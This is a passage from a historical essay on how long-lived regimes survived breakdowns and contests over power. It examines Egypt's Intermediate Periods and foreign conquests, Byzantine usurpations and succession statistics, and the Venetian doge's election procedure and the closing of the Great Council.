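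Stantis and colleagues took the local range from animal bones at the site. The teeth of 40 of the 75 people fell outside that range, so those 40 must have grown up elsewhere. Immigrants were more common among the 36 people from before Hyksos rule than among the 35 from the time of it, and 77% of the women had come from elsewhere, a far higher share than among the men. An invasion should instead have brought an influx of newcomers, mostly men, when the Hyksos took power. Stantis and colleagues concluded that the Hyksos rulers' ancestors had moved to Egypt during the Middle Kingdom and lived there for generations before the Hyksos took power from within.

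People from elsewhere along the Nile would look local in the isotope data, because the river's silt gives the whole valley similar ratios. Nobody has found the tomb of a Hyksos king, so the teeth come from well-off townspeople whose link to the rulers is indirect. The Hyksos-period burials also span about a century, so they could include the children of an invading army, who would have grown up in the Delta and counted as locals. The isotopes are therefore better evidence that Avaris was already a city of immigrants than that the Hyksos took it over without force.

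Excavation at the site also supports a gradual takeover. *Exploratory palynological studies at the Tell el-Daba'a-Avaris archaeological site*, a study of ancient pollen, reports that the earliest newcomers were already partly Egyptian in their habits, although some of their houses were of a Syrian type. Stantis and colleagues note that a large temple from before the Hyksos period stayed in use and that the boundaries between plots of land did not move. A foreign army would probably have disturbed both.

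If this is right, the Middle Kingdom lost the north because it failed to enforce its rule there, rather than through conquest, as Manetho claimed. It lost the region to people who had lived under its own kings, in a city that had served as one of its administrative centres. The rapid turnover of kings presumably contributed, but it is unclear how so many men came to the throne in so short a time.

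Reunification again came from Thebes. King Kamose complained in an inscription that he had to share Egypt with an Asiatic and a Nubian. He also claimed to have captured a letter in which the Hyksos king invited the ruler of Kush, in Nubia, to attack Thebes from behind. Kamose's successor, Ahmose, took Avaris using chariots and other weapons that had come from the Near East, and founded the New Kingdom around 1550 BC. Ahmose gave land to men who had fought for him, which gave soldiers across the country a reason to want the new dynasty to last. Katary describes a lawsuit from the reign of Ramesses II, about three centuries later, in which branches of one family disputed an estate that Ahmose had granted to a ship's captain for bravery against the Hyksos.

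### The Third Intermediate Period: kings, priests and Libyan chiefs

The New Kingdom was Egypt's richest period, and much of the wealth went to the temple of Amun at Thebes. Under Ramesses XI, the last New Kingdom king, the crown fell behind on the wages of the workmen who built the royal tombs. A papyrus from his twelfth year, which Katary discusses, records a scribe travelling to collect grain for the arrears. When he returned, the mayor of Thebes and the singers of Amun took charge of the grain and stored it. The king had to rely on Theban officials even to pay his own craftsmen.

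The high priest of Amun became the effective ruler of the south. The Egyptian Ministry of Tourism and Antiquities' *Third Intermediate Period* notes that he also held the country's highest military office, so he had troops as well as grain. He had religious legitimacy because, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Third Intermediate Period of Egypt*, the priests consulted Amun directly on every aspect of government, which made the god something like the king of Thebes. When Ramesses XI died, around 1069 BC, the throne passed to the high priest's relative Smendes, who ruled from Tanis in the Delta.

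This division was far more peaceful than the two before it. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes relations between Tanis and Thebes as generally good. The two ruling houses intermarried, and the south governed itself while recognising the king in Tanis. The king could no longer enforce his rule in the south at all, though few people may have been worse off as a result.

In 945 BC Shoshenq I became the first king from a family whose Libyan ancestors had settled in Egypt. He made one of his sons high priest at Thebes, which brought the army and the temple back under the royal family. Appointing relatives secured loyalty for about a century. But it also gave several royal sons armies and temple estates of their own, and their descendants became rivals with better claims to the throne than any governor had ever had. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, dates the new split to after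 the reign of Osorkon II. A civil war at Thebes followed, and then Egypt broke up into small states under local kings and chiefs.

Egypt was already divided when outside powers invaded. Kings of Kush conquered the country from the south in the eighth century BC and ruled as the Twenty-fifth Dynasty. The Assyrians then invaded from the north-east and drove them out. The Egyptian Ministry of Tourism and Antiquities' *Late Period* says that the Assyrian king Assurbanipal installed the rulers of Sais, a city in the western Delta, to govern on his behalf.

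One of them, Psamtik I, came to power in 664 BC and reunited Egypt as Assyria's hold weakened. He hired Greek and Carian soldiers and allied himself with Gyges, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey. Thebes took him longer, and the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Egypt in the Late Period* dates his control of it to 656 BC. He gained the city without a battle and had the God's Wife of Amun, a priestess with great wealth and influence there, adopt his daughter Nitocris as her heir. *More light on Saite period* (2018), an article in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Ahram, interprets the inscription recording the adoption as a sign that he moved south peacefully and respected Theban religious custom.

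The Third Intermediate Period therefore began when the state failed to enforce its rule, and it continued as the state failed to control factions. Kush and Assyria determined how it ended but did not start it.

### Why the same kingship returned

Egypt's regime lasted so long mostly because it recovered after breaking down. Its unbroken stretches of united rule lasted roughly 920 years up to the First Intermediate Period, 405 in the Middle Kingdom, 480 in the New Kingdom, 140 under Psamtik's dynasty, and 60 under the last native kings in the fourth century BC. They averaged about 400 years, only about a third longer than the 298 that Ciliberti found for empires.

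The recoveries were possible partly because the lower levels kept working when the top broke down. During the Third Intermediate Period, according to Seshat, the kings and the high priests each ran a bureaucracy under a vizier, much as earlier rulers had. Temples kept their estates and scribes, and villages went on farming by the flood. A conqueror from Thebes or Sais could take over several small states that already worked in the same way, instead of building a new one. The Nile also helped, because boats drift north with the current and sail south on the prevailing wind, so a ruler who controlled the river could move troops and grain to almost any town in the country.

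Egyptians outside the court had also come to share its culture. Bussmann argues that the Old Kingdom's central administration at first imagined the country in ways that did not match provincial practice, and that a truly large-scale state began as the Old Kingdom ended, when central and local models merged. According to World History Encyclopedia's *First Intermediate Period of Egypt*, funerary texts once reserved for the king spread to officials and ordinary people during that period. If so, the collapse of the court at Memphis spread its ideas more widely.

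Rivals also competed for the same office. Theban princes, Hyksos kings, Libyan chiefs and Kushite conquerors all used a pharaoh's titles. The title they most wanted, king of Upper and Lower Egypt, made any division of the country look temporary. A ruler who wanted to break away permanently would have had to give up the most prestigious claim available to him.

How much stayed the same is less certain, because most of the evidence is royal art and inscriptions, and a new ruler with a doubtful claim had good reason to look traditional. Kreiter (2011), in *On the use of a historic mode of kingship in visual material*, argues that the kings at Tanis deliberately used an older image of kingship to make their rule look legitimate. The way Egypt was governed could change a good deal while that image stayed the same, as it did at Thebes when a god's oracle began to give the orders. But each time,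 Egypt returned to the rule that a single king, sacred and usually hereditary, should govern the whole valley, which is why the Intermediate Periods count as breakdowns rather than the end of the regime.

### The foreign conquests

Psamtik's dynasty lost Egypt to Persia in 525 BC, when the army of the Persian king Cambyses II defeated Psamtik III, who had reigned for about six months. Having a new king may have weakened Egypt, but there was no sign of provincial revolt or a rival claimant, so the obvious conclusion is that an outside power brought the dynasty down. Cambyses took a pharaoh's titles, which an Egyptian official named Udjahorresnet says he composed. The Persian kings who followed mostly lived in Persia and governed Egypt through a deputy.

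Egyptians regained their independence in 404 BC, during a struggle over the Persian throne, and kept it for about sixty years. *Late Dynastic Period*, an encyclopedia entry on those years, describes rulers whose reigns often began and ended violently under Dynasties 28 and 29. Dynasty 30 was strong, and only an outside power ended its rule. The kings spent much of their military and diplomatic effort on keeping Persia out, but Persia conquered them in 343 BC. This is the best evidence that a pharaonic government in fairly good order could still lose to a larger empire.

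| Conquest | Rulers who lost Egypt | Condition of the government | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 525 BC, Persia | Psamtik's dynasty | United, with a new king | Persian rule until 404 BC, then native kings |
| 343 BC, Persia | Dynasty 30 | United and fairly stable | Persian rule for about eleven years |
| 332 BC, Alexander the Great | Persia | Governor surrendered without a fight | Macedonian rule, then the Ptolemies |
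| 30 BC, Rome | The Ptolemies | Weak after long family wars over the throne | A Roman province |

In the Intermediate Periods, some part of the country was always free to start a recovery. Thebes had its own rulers while Herakleopolis and Avaris held the north, and Psamtik could build up Sais because the Assyrians withdrew. After 332 BC no such base lasted. The Ptolemies lived in Egypt, at Alexandria, and had no distant homeland to withdraw to. From about 205 BC, Egyptian rebels set up their own kings with pharaonic names at Thebes and held much of the south for nearly twenty years. The revolt resembled the start of earlier reunifications from Thebes, but the Ptolemies put it down in 186 BC with an army that relied heavily on Greek and other foreign soldiers.

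The Ptolemies also fought among themselves over the succession. For generations, brothers, sisters and cousins competed for the throne and appealed to Rome for support. Cleopatra VII held it partly because Julius Caesar took her side in a war with her brother. She later joined Mark Antony against Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, and lost. The disputed successions gave Rome opportunities to intervene, but it might well have taken Egypt without them, since it had absorbed every other large kingdom on the Mediterranean. The requirement that failed was therefore again the one concerning outside power.

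The annexation of 30 BC also changed how Egypt's ruler was chosen. The Ptolemies were a Macedonian family, but they lived in Egypt and inherited the throne there. Afterwards politics in Rome, and increasingly the Roman army, determined who became emperor, and a Roman prefect governed Egypt for him. Temple carvers kept depicting the emperors as pharaohs for more than two centuries, though few emperors ever visited the country.

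## Choosing the next ruler: Byzantine usurpations

Like earlier Roman emperors, the Byzantine emperors in Constantinople had no binding law of succession. Their own subjects or relatives overthrew about four in ten of them. Yet the imperial office lasted more than a thousand years, which counts against the claim that a regime must pass on power safely to last.

### The trouble with heirs

Most autocrats who lose power lose it to people close to them. Between 1946 and 2008, most authoritarian rulers left office by unconstitutional means, and members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those exits (figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik, cited in Kokkonen and Sundell 2014, *Delivering Stability*).

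Kokkonen and Sundell explain why a ruler's eventual death makes this worse. His supporters stay loyal partly because they expect him to keep rewarding them. If he has named no heir, they know a fight will follow his death. Each then has a reason to prepare for it, or even to start it early, because others tend to rally around whoever has just carried out a successful coup. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem.

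Naming an heir settles who will rule next but creates what the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem. The heir attracts followers and will take the throne when the ruler dies, so he may not want to wait. A brother or a general as old as the ruler is more dangerous because he may never get his turn, while a young son can expect many years on the throne if he is patient.

The economist Gordon Tullock therefore thought that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits automatically, was the safest arrangement for an autocrat. The elite know who comes next, and the heir is usually young. Primogeniture also produces child rulers and incompetent ones, a risk that Rousseau thought people had accepted to avoid disputes over choosing good kings.

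Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that in 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1799, heirs and other relatives on balance reduced a monarch's risk of losing the throne. Male relatives mainly deterred challengers from outside the family and made civil war less likely.

### How a person became emperor

In theory God chose the Byzantine emperor, and the army, the senate and the people of Constantinople revealed the choice by acclaiming him. The patriarch, the head of the Church in Constantinople, then usually crowned him. An army in the provinces could acclaim its own general, but he became emperor in practice only when the officials in the capital accepted him.

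Reigning emperors tried to settle the succession early by crowning a son as co-emperor. A son born during his father's reign also had the prestige of being "born in the purple", after the purple palace chamber where empresses gave birth. Neither honour gave a son a legal right to succeed. In 1143 Manuel I took the throne ahead of his elder brother Isaac.

Other emperors came to power through adoption or marriage. Justinian's family, in the sixth century, relied entirely on adoption. According to *The Glory of Ruling Makes All Things Permissible* (Davidson 2017), four of the twelve emperors who reigned between 1028 and 1081 owed the throne to marriage, three of them as successive husbands of the empress Zoe. Her uncle, Basil II, had refused to let her or her sister marry while he lived, and Davidson suspects that he knew from experience how dangerous an imperial in-law could be.

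Byzantine rebels could justify themselves with accepted political thought. The emperor was "living law" and no human court could judge him, but if he ruled unjustly he became a tyrant, and people did not owe a tyrant obedience. Kekaumenos, an eleventh-century writer who had probably commanded troops, advised people to obey the emperor's laws as long as he legislated well. Emperors took the argument seriously. When Alexios I learned that a nobleman was plotting against him, he told his advisers to leave the man alone to avoid giving him a pretext.

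### How many emperors lost the throne

*Rulers of Byzantium*, from the Washington research library Dumbarton Oaks, lists 88 emperors and empresses between the division of the Roman Empire in 395 and the Ottoman conquest of 1453, and classifies how each reign ended.

| How the reign ended | Rulers |
| --- | --- |
| Natural death | 47 |
| Deposed, then exiled or sent to a monastery | 11 |
| Murdered in the palace, in church or by an uncle | 8 |
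| Deposed and mutilated | 7 |
| Killed in a military revolt | 6 |
| Deposed, imprisoned and later executed | 3 |
| Deposed, but continued in politics | 2 |
| Killed by foreigners in battle | 2 |
| Killed by a mob | 1 |
| Retired | 1 |

Subjects or relatives therefore removed 38 of the 88 (43%). *Numbers & Statistics about the Emperors*, a page on the enthusiast's website Byzantine Chronicle, starts earlier and lists 95 reigns, of which 37 (39%) ended in murder, deposition or abdication. By its count, at least 17 emperors became monks, some willingly.

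Mutilation, usually blinding, was meant to make a deposed emperor unfit to rule. Davidson lists five emperors whom rivals blinded between 713 and 1261 in palace coups alone. But Justinian II, whose nose was cut off in 695, took back the throne ten years later.

Davidson counts usurpations instead of reigns, and finds 44 successful ones between 306 and 1453. Davidson defines a usurper as someone who claimed the title without the previous emperor's permission or, if that emperor was dead, without the approval of the empress or the senate. The count includes only usurpers whom state officials recognised, so it leaves out hundreds of failed plots and revolts. Even Constantine VII, who was born to a reigning emperor, counts as a usurper because he removed his in-laws from power in 945. Only 15 of the 44 usurpers established a succession when they died.

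Armies brought 23 usurpers to power and palace coups brought 20, with some overlap. Crowds in Constantinople put an emperor on the throne without an army or a palace coup only three times, in 695, 1042 and 1185.

Successful usurpations averaged one every 26 years, but they came in clusters. Nineteen of the 44 fall in three periods that add up to about seventy years: seven from 695 to 717, six from 1055 to 1081 and six from 1183 to 1205. There were none between 475 and 602 or between 1081 and 1183.

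Most violent deaths of Roman and Byzantine emperors came in the early years of a reign, according to *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020), which studied 175 emperors. Of the 69 emperors up to 395, 43 died violently. The paper's totals imply about 33 violent deaths among the 106 later emperors, or half the earlier rate. Ramos and colleagues attribute the change to geography and better administration. But Byzantine usurpers often blinded a rival or made him a monk when earlier ones would probably have killed him, so the later emperors' hold on the throne improved less than these figures suggest.

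### The rise of Romanos Lekapenos

The career of Romanos Lekapenos, an admiral who made himself emperor in 920, shows both problems that Kokkonen and Sundell describe. The chronicles that record it are partial, and some of their claims about his rivals may be his own propaganda.

Constantine VII was six when his father, Leo VI, died in 912. His uncle Alexander ruled for thirteen months and allegedly considered castrating the boy, which would have barred him from the throne. When Alexander died, he left a council of seven regents under the patriarch, Nicholas, who sent the boy's mother, Zoe, to a convent. (She was not the Zoe who married three emperors a century later.) Almost at once a general tried to force his way into the palace, and the guards killed him. Then the Bulgarian ruler Symeon marched on the capital. The regents persuaded him to leave by promising that Constantine would marry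 Symeon's daughter. The bargain was so humiliating that Zoe was able to return in a coup in February 914, with the help of the chief chamberlain, and call off the marriage.

In August 917 the Bulgarians routed the imperial army at Anchialos, on the Black Sea. Romanos, whose fleet should have supported the army, had reportedly sailed home after quarrelling with another commander. A court condemned him to blinding for desertion, but one of the original regents intervened and saved his sight.

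By early 919 Leo Phokas, the general who had lost at Anchialos, was said to want the throne. He was related to the chamberlain by marriage. Constantine's tutor had the boy write to Romanos asking for protection, and Romanos sailed into the city and arrested the chamberlain. When the government sent people to negotiate the chamberlain's release, a crowd threw stones at them. The tutor and the patriarch removed Zoe from power and dismissed Leo, who proposed an alliance to Romanos. Romanos agreed and then informed the patriarch.

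Romanos still had his troops in the capital. On 24 March 919 he sailed into the palace harbour and forced the patriarch out of the government. Before he could enter the palace, he had to swear on a relic of the True Cross that he would not harm the emperor. He then prostrated himself before Constantine in a palace chapel and became commander of the palace guard. In April his daughter married Constantine, and Romanos took the title "father of the emperor".

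Leo Phokas then rebelled, claiming that he too was defending Constantine. Romanos offered Leo's officers money and promotions and circulated an imperial document that called Leo a tyrant. Leo's soldiers deserted, and he was captured and blinded. Romanos accused Zoe and the tutor of plotting, removed them, and had himself crowned co-emperor in December 920.

Romanos crowned three of his own sons. The eldest ranked above Constantine from 927 and died in 931. In December 944 the other two, with Constantine's involvement, deposed their father and sent him to a monastery. Romanos thus faced the crown-prince problem from heirs he had created himself. A few weeks later Constantine removed the brothers too and ruled until his death in 959.

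Throughout, no one proposed to abolish the throne or set up a separate state. Even Leo Phokas rebelled in the name of the child emperor.

### Did usurpation weaken the empire?

The case that usurpations weakened the empire rests largely on the damage done during the fights for the throne. In 602 an army on the Danube mutinied, marched on the capital and made an officer, Phokas, emperor. Phokas had the previous emperor, Maurice, and his sons killed. The Persian king, who owed his own throne to Maurice, used the murder to justify a war that lasted until 628. Persia occupied Syria and Egypt, and Arab armies took both for good soon after the exhausted empire recovered them.

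In 1071 Turkish forces captured the emperor Romanos IV at the battle of Manzikert, in eastern Anatolia. His opponents in Constantinople declared him deposed, fought him when he came back, and blinded him. Several generals then competed for the throne, taking troops out of Anatolia and hiring Turks to fight for them. One of these generals, Nikephoros Botaneiates, won in 1078, and Alexios Komnenos overthrew him in 1081. By then the Turks held most of Anatolia, although the empire had lost little land in the battle itself.

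Dias argues in *Popular Participation in Byzantine Politics* that succession within a dynasty brought stability and avoided civil wars, which always did serious damage. Davidson cites a study by the historian Warren Treadgold, who found that rebellions were most likely after major defeats, when the empire's defences could least withstand them.

Anthony Kaldellis reads the same record differently, seeing the empire as still essentially a Roman republic that the emperor managed for the common good but did not own. In *The Byzantine Republic*, he argues that individual emperors had a weak hold on power while the imperial institution was stable, and that rebellions were part of how the system worked. There were no elections, but he told the interview site Thought Economics that a new emperor needed popular consent, and that people had informal ways of giving or refusing it.

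*The Byzantine Republic* estimates that a revolt occurred about every ten years and finds that just under a fifth of full military rebellions succeeded, according to the Friesian School's online essay on the book. Emperors therefore beat most of their challengers, but faced them often enough that they had to care what people thought.

The best evidence for Kaldellis's view comes from usurpers who did well. Leo III took the throne in 717, the seventh successful usurper in 22 years. Within months an Arab army and fleet besieged Constantinople, and he defeated them. Alexios I recovered much of western Anatolia, and his family kept the throne for a century.

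One difficulty with the argument is that it may overstate how much the people mattered. According to a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Kaldellis found only one case, the Nika riots of 532, in which an emperor defied the people of the capital and kept his throne. Davidson points out that emperors often put down smaller riots, and that Kaldellis gives no rule for telling a determined crowd from a minor one. If a crowd's determination is judged by whether it succeeded, the finding is nearly true by definition. Angelakis (2019), in *Byzantine Political Theory*, thinks that treating revolt as a mechanism of popular sovereignty "goes too far", because the army and the elite also chose emperors and the people had no formal way to take part.

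The reviewer also objects that historians have found subjects restraining Ottoman sultans and Ming emperors, whose states did not derive from republican Rome. The pattern may be common to large premodern states.

Usurpers did not particularly target bad rulers. Davidson finds that children and empresses were especially at risk. Child emperors had not yet had a chance to govern badly. Alexios II was about fourteen when his relative Andronikos had him killed in 1183, and John IV was about eleven when Michael VIII had him blinded in 1261. The people who gained from usurpation were those who commanded troops or had friends in the palace, and some of them became good emperors.

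Kaldellis's strongest claim is that usurpation left the political order intact. The claim that it improved the quality of emperors is much weaker. Both could be true even if the contests did harm. Treadgold's finding fits both sides, since a revolt after a defeat may punish a failed emperor and also help the enemy.

### What other monarchies suggest

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him, forced him out or killed him in a civil war.

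| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 |
| Election by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 |

Byzantium looks like an elective monarchy in this table. The 88 rulers Dumbarton Oaks lists reigned for an average of 12 years, and rivals removed 43% of them.

To test whether stable kingdoms were simply more likely to adopt primogeniture, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, using the 12 that changed their succession rules. The risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by sons. That result is harder to interpret, because a usurper who seizes the throne usually prevents the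 son from inheriting it.

Of the 19 states in the study that used primogeniture throughout, ten still existed in 1800, and only one fell to a foreign conqueror. All 11 that kept to election or inheritance by brothers lost their independence, nine of them, including Byzantium, through conquest.

Geography may explain much of this difference, which weakens the evidence that Byzantium's succession rules caused its fall. Most of the nine were in eastern or south-eastern Europe, where the Mongols and Ottomans were expanding, while most of the primogeniture states were further west. The Ottomans had no primogeniture either. When they conquered Constantinople, a sultan's sons competed for the throne, and the winner could have his brothers killed. Kokkonen and Sundell call the evidence on state survival tentative. They also found that primogeniture at first made foreign enemies more likely to depose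 a monarch, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares the reigns of Christian kings and Muslim sultans. They were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian reigns then grew longer. Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on feudal lords, who could bargain for limits on royal power and then had less reason to rebel. Sultans used mamluks, slave soldiers from non-Muslim lands, so local notables had little to bargain with.

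Kokkonen and Sundell's data only partly support this explanation. Monarchs in states with parliaments were about half as likely to lose the throne as others, but this difference disappeared when each state was compared only with itself over time, while the effect of primogeniture remained. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) used data on more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe to dispute the idea that European rulers were exceptionally secure. It argued that marriage and inheritance customs deserve more attention than formal political institutions.

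China is the closest parallel to Byzantium because it was also a very old state with many short reigns. Haywood and colleagues found that Chinese reigns between 221 BC and AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, which works out at about 7% a year, so half were over within ten years. An emperor's age when he took the throne did not affect the rate. They concluded that a stable society doesn't need a stable ruler or guarantee one. The rate covers every way a reign can end, including illness, so it does not contradict the finding that violent deaths in Rome and Byzantium came early in a reign.

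### Why the empire outlasted its emperors

A Byzantine usurper wanted the empire whole, because its taxes paid for the army and officials that made the throne worth having. To get it he had to take Constantinople, almost always with help from people inside. Byzantine troops got past the city's land walls without such help only once, in 743. Contests therefore usually ended when one candidate won over enough of the guards, officials and citizens, who then kept their places under the new emperor. According to Shortform's *#498*, a summary of a June 2026 interview, Kaldellis attributed the empire's long life partly to flexible institutions and the absence of major separatist movements.

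Usurpers also had reasons to preserve what they had seized. Dumbarton Oaks' *Interlopers and Usurpers* notes that some found it useful to marry into the ruling dynasty or share the throne with it instead of exterminating it. This became more common over time. Of the 24 successful usurpers after 920, Davidson classes 22 as relatives of the imperial family or men who took power as guardians or co-rulers of the existing emperor. These insiders had the most to lose if the system that gave them their rank collapsed.

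The requirement that a regime pass on power safely should therefore be read more narrowly. Byzantium repeatedly failed to protect its emperors, but contests for the throne usually stayed within rules that the winner had an interest in maintaining. Egypt's regime also survived many changes of dynasty, though its contests split the country more often.

That was enough to last a millennium, but not to last forever. Forty-three of the usurpations Davidson counts fall between 330 and 1453. If each had carried a 5% chance of destroying the regime, the chance of surviving them all would have been only 11%. At 2% it would have been 42%, so the danger per usurpation was probably low. The regime may also have been lucky, since it was chosen for its long life. Even at 2%, one usurpation every 26 years means a risk of nearly 0.08% a year, which is about 1,100 times too high for a 50% chance of lasting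 a million years.

The danger was greatest when a claimant went abroad for soldiers. In 1203 the son of a deposed emperor brought a crusading army to Constantinople to restore his father, and the following year the crusaders took the city for themselves.

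## Keeping the ruling class united: the Venetian Republic

Contenders fought over the Byzantine throne because the winner controlled the empire's taxes, army and appointments. Venice's head of state, the doge, controlled none of these alone. Between 1032 and 1355, the city's leading families took away most of the doge's powers, made his election very hard to rig, made their own seats in government hereditary, and set up a committee to hunt down anyone who tried to undo these changes. Over the next 442 years, no noble made a serious attempt to seize the state. In 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the nobles voted to dissolve the republic.

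### Limits on the doge

Early Venice had the same trouble with rulers as Byzantium. Doges were supposed to be elected, but Puga and Trefler found in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that every doge from 810 to 1032 was related to another doge, and that most came from three dynasties. Opponents often murdered doges or forced them out.

In 1032 a silk merchant, Domenico Flabanico, became doge after leading a revolt against the last of those dynasties. From then on a doge could not appoint his successor and had to abide by the decisions of two judges. Puga and Trefler attribute these limits to the growth of trade with the eastern Mediterranean, which had made a fairly large group of merchants rich enough to insist on them.

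In 1171 the Byzantine emperor arrested some 10,000 Venetians living in his empire. Doge Vitale Michiel II took a fleet east to free them, but it came home in disarray, and a crowd killed him in May 1172. The leading merchants then set up the Great Council, an elected assembly with a limited franchise, and made each new doge swear a public oath that restricted his powers. He could not, for instance, take state property or preside over cases against himself. The council added restrictions at each doge's election. The doge also had to consult six councillors whom the council elected, and by 1192 he could do almost nothing without their approval.

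Later oaths restricted the doge further. He could not open official letters alone and rarely left the palace, and after his death a commission examined his conduct and could make his heirs repay money. He was also expected to cover some state expenses himself. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) point out in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that some nobles may not have wanted the job, and that the best way to avoid it was much the same as the best way to get it. A noble would gather a large group of supporters and control the electoral committees, except that he would have them choose someone else.

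### The election of 1268

Under the rules of 1178, four men chose forty, and the forty elected the doge by majority. In 1229 the forty split evenly and had to draw lots, so the Venetians added a forty-first elector. In 1268 they adopted a much longer procedure, which they used with minor changes until 1797.

| Round | Who takes part | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Great Council members aged 30 or over | A lottery picks 30 |
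| 2 | The 30 | A lottery keeps 9 |
| 3 | The 9 | They elect 40, each with at least 7 votes |
| 4 | The 40 | A lottery keeps 12 |
| 5 | The 12 | They elect 25, each with at least 9 votes |
| 6 | The 25 | A lottery keeps 9 |
| 7 | The 9 | They elect 45, each with at least 7 votes |
| 8 | The 45 | A lottery keeps 11 |
| 9 | The 11 | They elect 41, each with at least 9 votes |
| 10 | The 41 | They elect the doge with at least 25 votes |

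No family could have two men in the same group. In the voting rounds, each elector voted on every name and could approve as many as he liked. If too few names reached the threshold, the group voted again.

From 1328 a boy drew the lots. On election day the youngest member of the doge's council went to pray at St Mark's and took the first boy he saw afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann note that a family could train a boy to cheat and have him waiting in the right place. *Doge*, a page on the city history website History Walks Venice, records that candidates' relatives could not sit among the forty-one after 1473, and that the Great Council had to approve each member from 1538.

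Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how the procedure affected each candidate's odds of winning. They assumed 480 voters, roughly the size of the council in 1268, divided into two blocs that each backed one candidate and never changed sides. In their model, a bloc with enough votes to meet the threshold fills the next group with its own men. If neither bloc has enough, the two must bargain, and each gets a share of the next group in proportion to its strength.

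Nearly everything then depends on the nine men left after round 2. A bloc with seven of the nine is certain to elect the doge. With six its chance is about 80%, with five 61%, with four 39% and with three 20%, while a bloc with two or fewer cannot win. From these figures one can work out a bloc's chances from its share of a large council:

| Share of the council | Chance of electing the doge | Chance under a simple majority vote |
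| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 7% | 0% |
| 30% | 19% | 0% |
| 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 75% | 88% | 100% |

Under simple majority voting, whoever can bribe or persuade just over half the voters wins everything. Under the Venetian rules, someone who wanted to be 90% sure of the result needed about 77% of the council. The rules were worse than majority voting at stopping small-scale bribery, since a fifth of the council had a 7% chance of winning instead of none. But they gave a large minority a reason to keep taking part. A minority of 138 out of 480 was more likely than not to reach a stage where the majority had to negotiate with it. Mowbray and Gollmann also found that if a doge shared a fixed reward equally among his supporters, each would expect to gain most by belonging to a bloc of about three-quarters of the council, compared with just over half under majority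 voting.

None of this explains why the election needed ten rounds. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version with almost identical results, and suspect the length was partly "security theatre", a public display meant to reassure. The nobles spent days showing one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the outcome. They cannot have calculated the odds, because probability theory did not exist yet, though they had plenty of experience with committees chosen by lot.

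*Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) focuses on the threshold of 25 votes out of 41. Voting among several candidates can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the losers always have a reason to reopen the question. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a large enough supermajority prevents this if voters' preferences are reasonably clustered. The size required depends on how many ways the candidates differ, but is never more than 64%. Twenty-five out of 41 is 61%, which is enough under their formula when candidates differ in up to seven ways. Coggins and Perali argue that the rule contributed to Venice's stability. However, the theorem is about large electorates, and may not apply to 41 men who had known each other all their lives.

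The 1268 rules deserve limited credit for ending the murder of doges and succession within families, because both problems were largely under control before the rules existed. No crowd or rival had murdered a doge since 1172, and no doge had come from his predecessor's own family since the middle of the eleventh century, although a son-in-law succeeded in 1130. Bargaining could also defeat the procedure. In 1423 Francesco Foscari went from 17 votes in the ninth ballot of the forty-one electors to 26 in the tenth, allegedly because his supporters had been voting for a hopeless candidate to lure others into backing Foscari, and then switched.

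The limits on the office probably mattered more. Kokkonen and Sundell found that rivals deposed about half of Europe's elected monarchs, but of the 75 doges elected after 1268, the nobles executed one and made a few others resign. Electors also preferred old men, so the average doge served just under seven years, compared with more than eleven before 1268. A disappointed family could therefore expect another chance fairly soon.

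Genoa, also a maritime republic with similar institutions, did much worse than Venice. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) reports that Genoa's stronger clans made cooperation difficult and that the city more than once had to call in an outside ruler to keep order. Rules that force rivals to negotiate work only if the rivals are willing to do so.

### The closing of the Great Council

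The council elected its members every year, and by the late thirteenth century its seats were highly sought after. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from the membership lists that survive for 1261–1296. In the 1260s, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them had half the total. By 1293–1296, 47 of the 162 had dropped out, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Most of the new families were in long-distance trade. Old families were losing ground, such as the Falier, who had already produced two doges but fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

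After four failed motions between 1286 and 1296, the older families won a change to the Great Council's membership rules on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the council during the previous four years would keep his seat if at least 12 of the 40 members of a smaller body, the Council of Forty, approved him. Outsiders faced a much harder route, which became harder over time. By the end of June 1310, a new man needed the approval of 30 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council. In 1319 the Great Council abolished elections to its seats, and in 1323 it restricted them to men whose fathers and grandfathers had held seats. Historians call the process the *Serrata*, or closure.

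The closure began with an expansion of the council, from an average of 415 members before 1297 to about 950 by 1323. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in 1293–1296, and 76 of those appear nowhere in the earlier lists. Puga and Trefler interpret this as a deal. The richest families wanted to keep competitors out of politics and then out of trade. That would have hurt enough people to provoke a successful revolt, so they first admitted the outsiders most able to lead one.

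It did not bring peace immediately. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 others forced their way into the council, apparently to kill several members and make the rest readmit the excluded. The authorities had overheard the plan and executed all twelve that night. On 15 June 1310 three nobles, Bajamonte Tiepolo, Marco Querini and Badoero Badoer, led armed columns towards St Mark's Square. A defector had betrayed them the night before, and a storm kept the columns from meeting.

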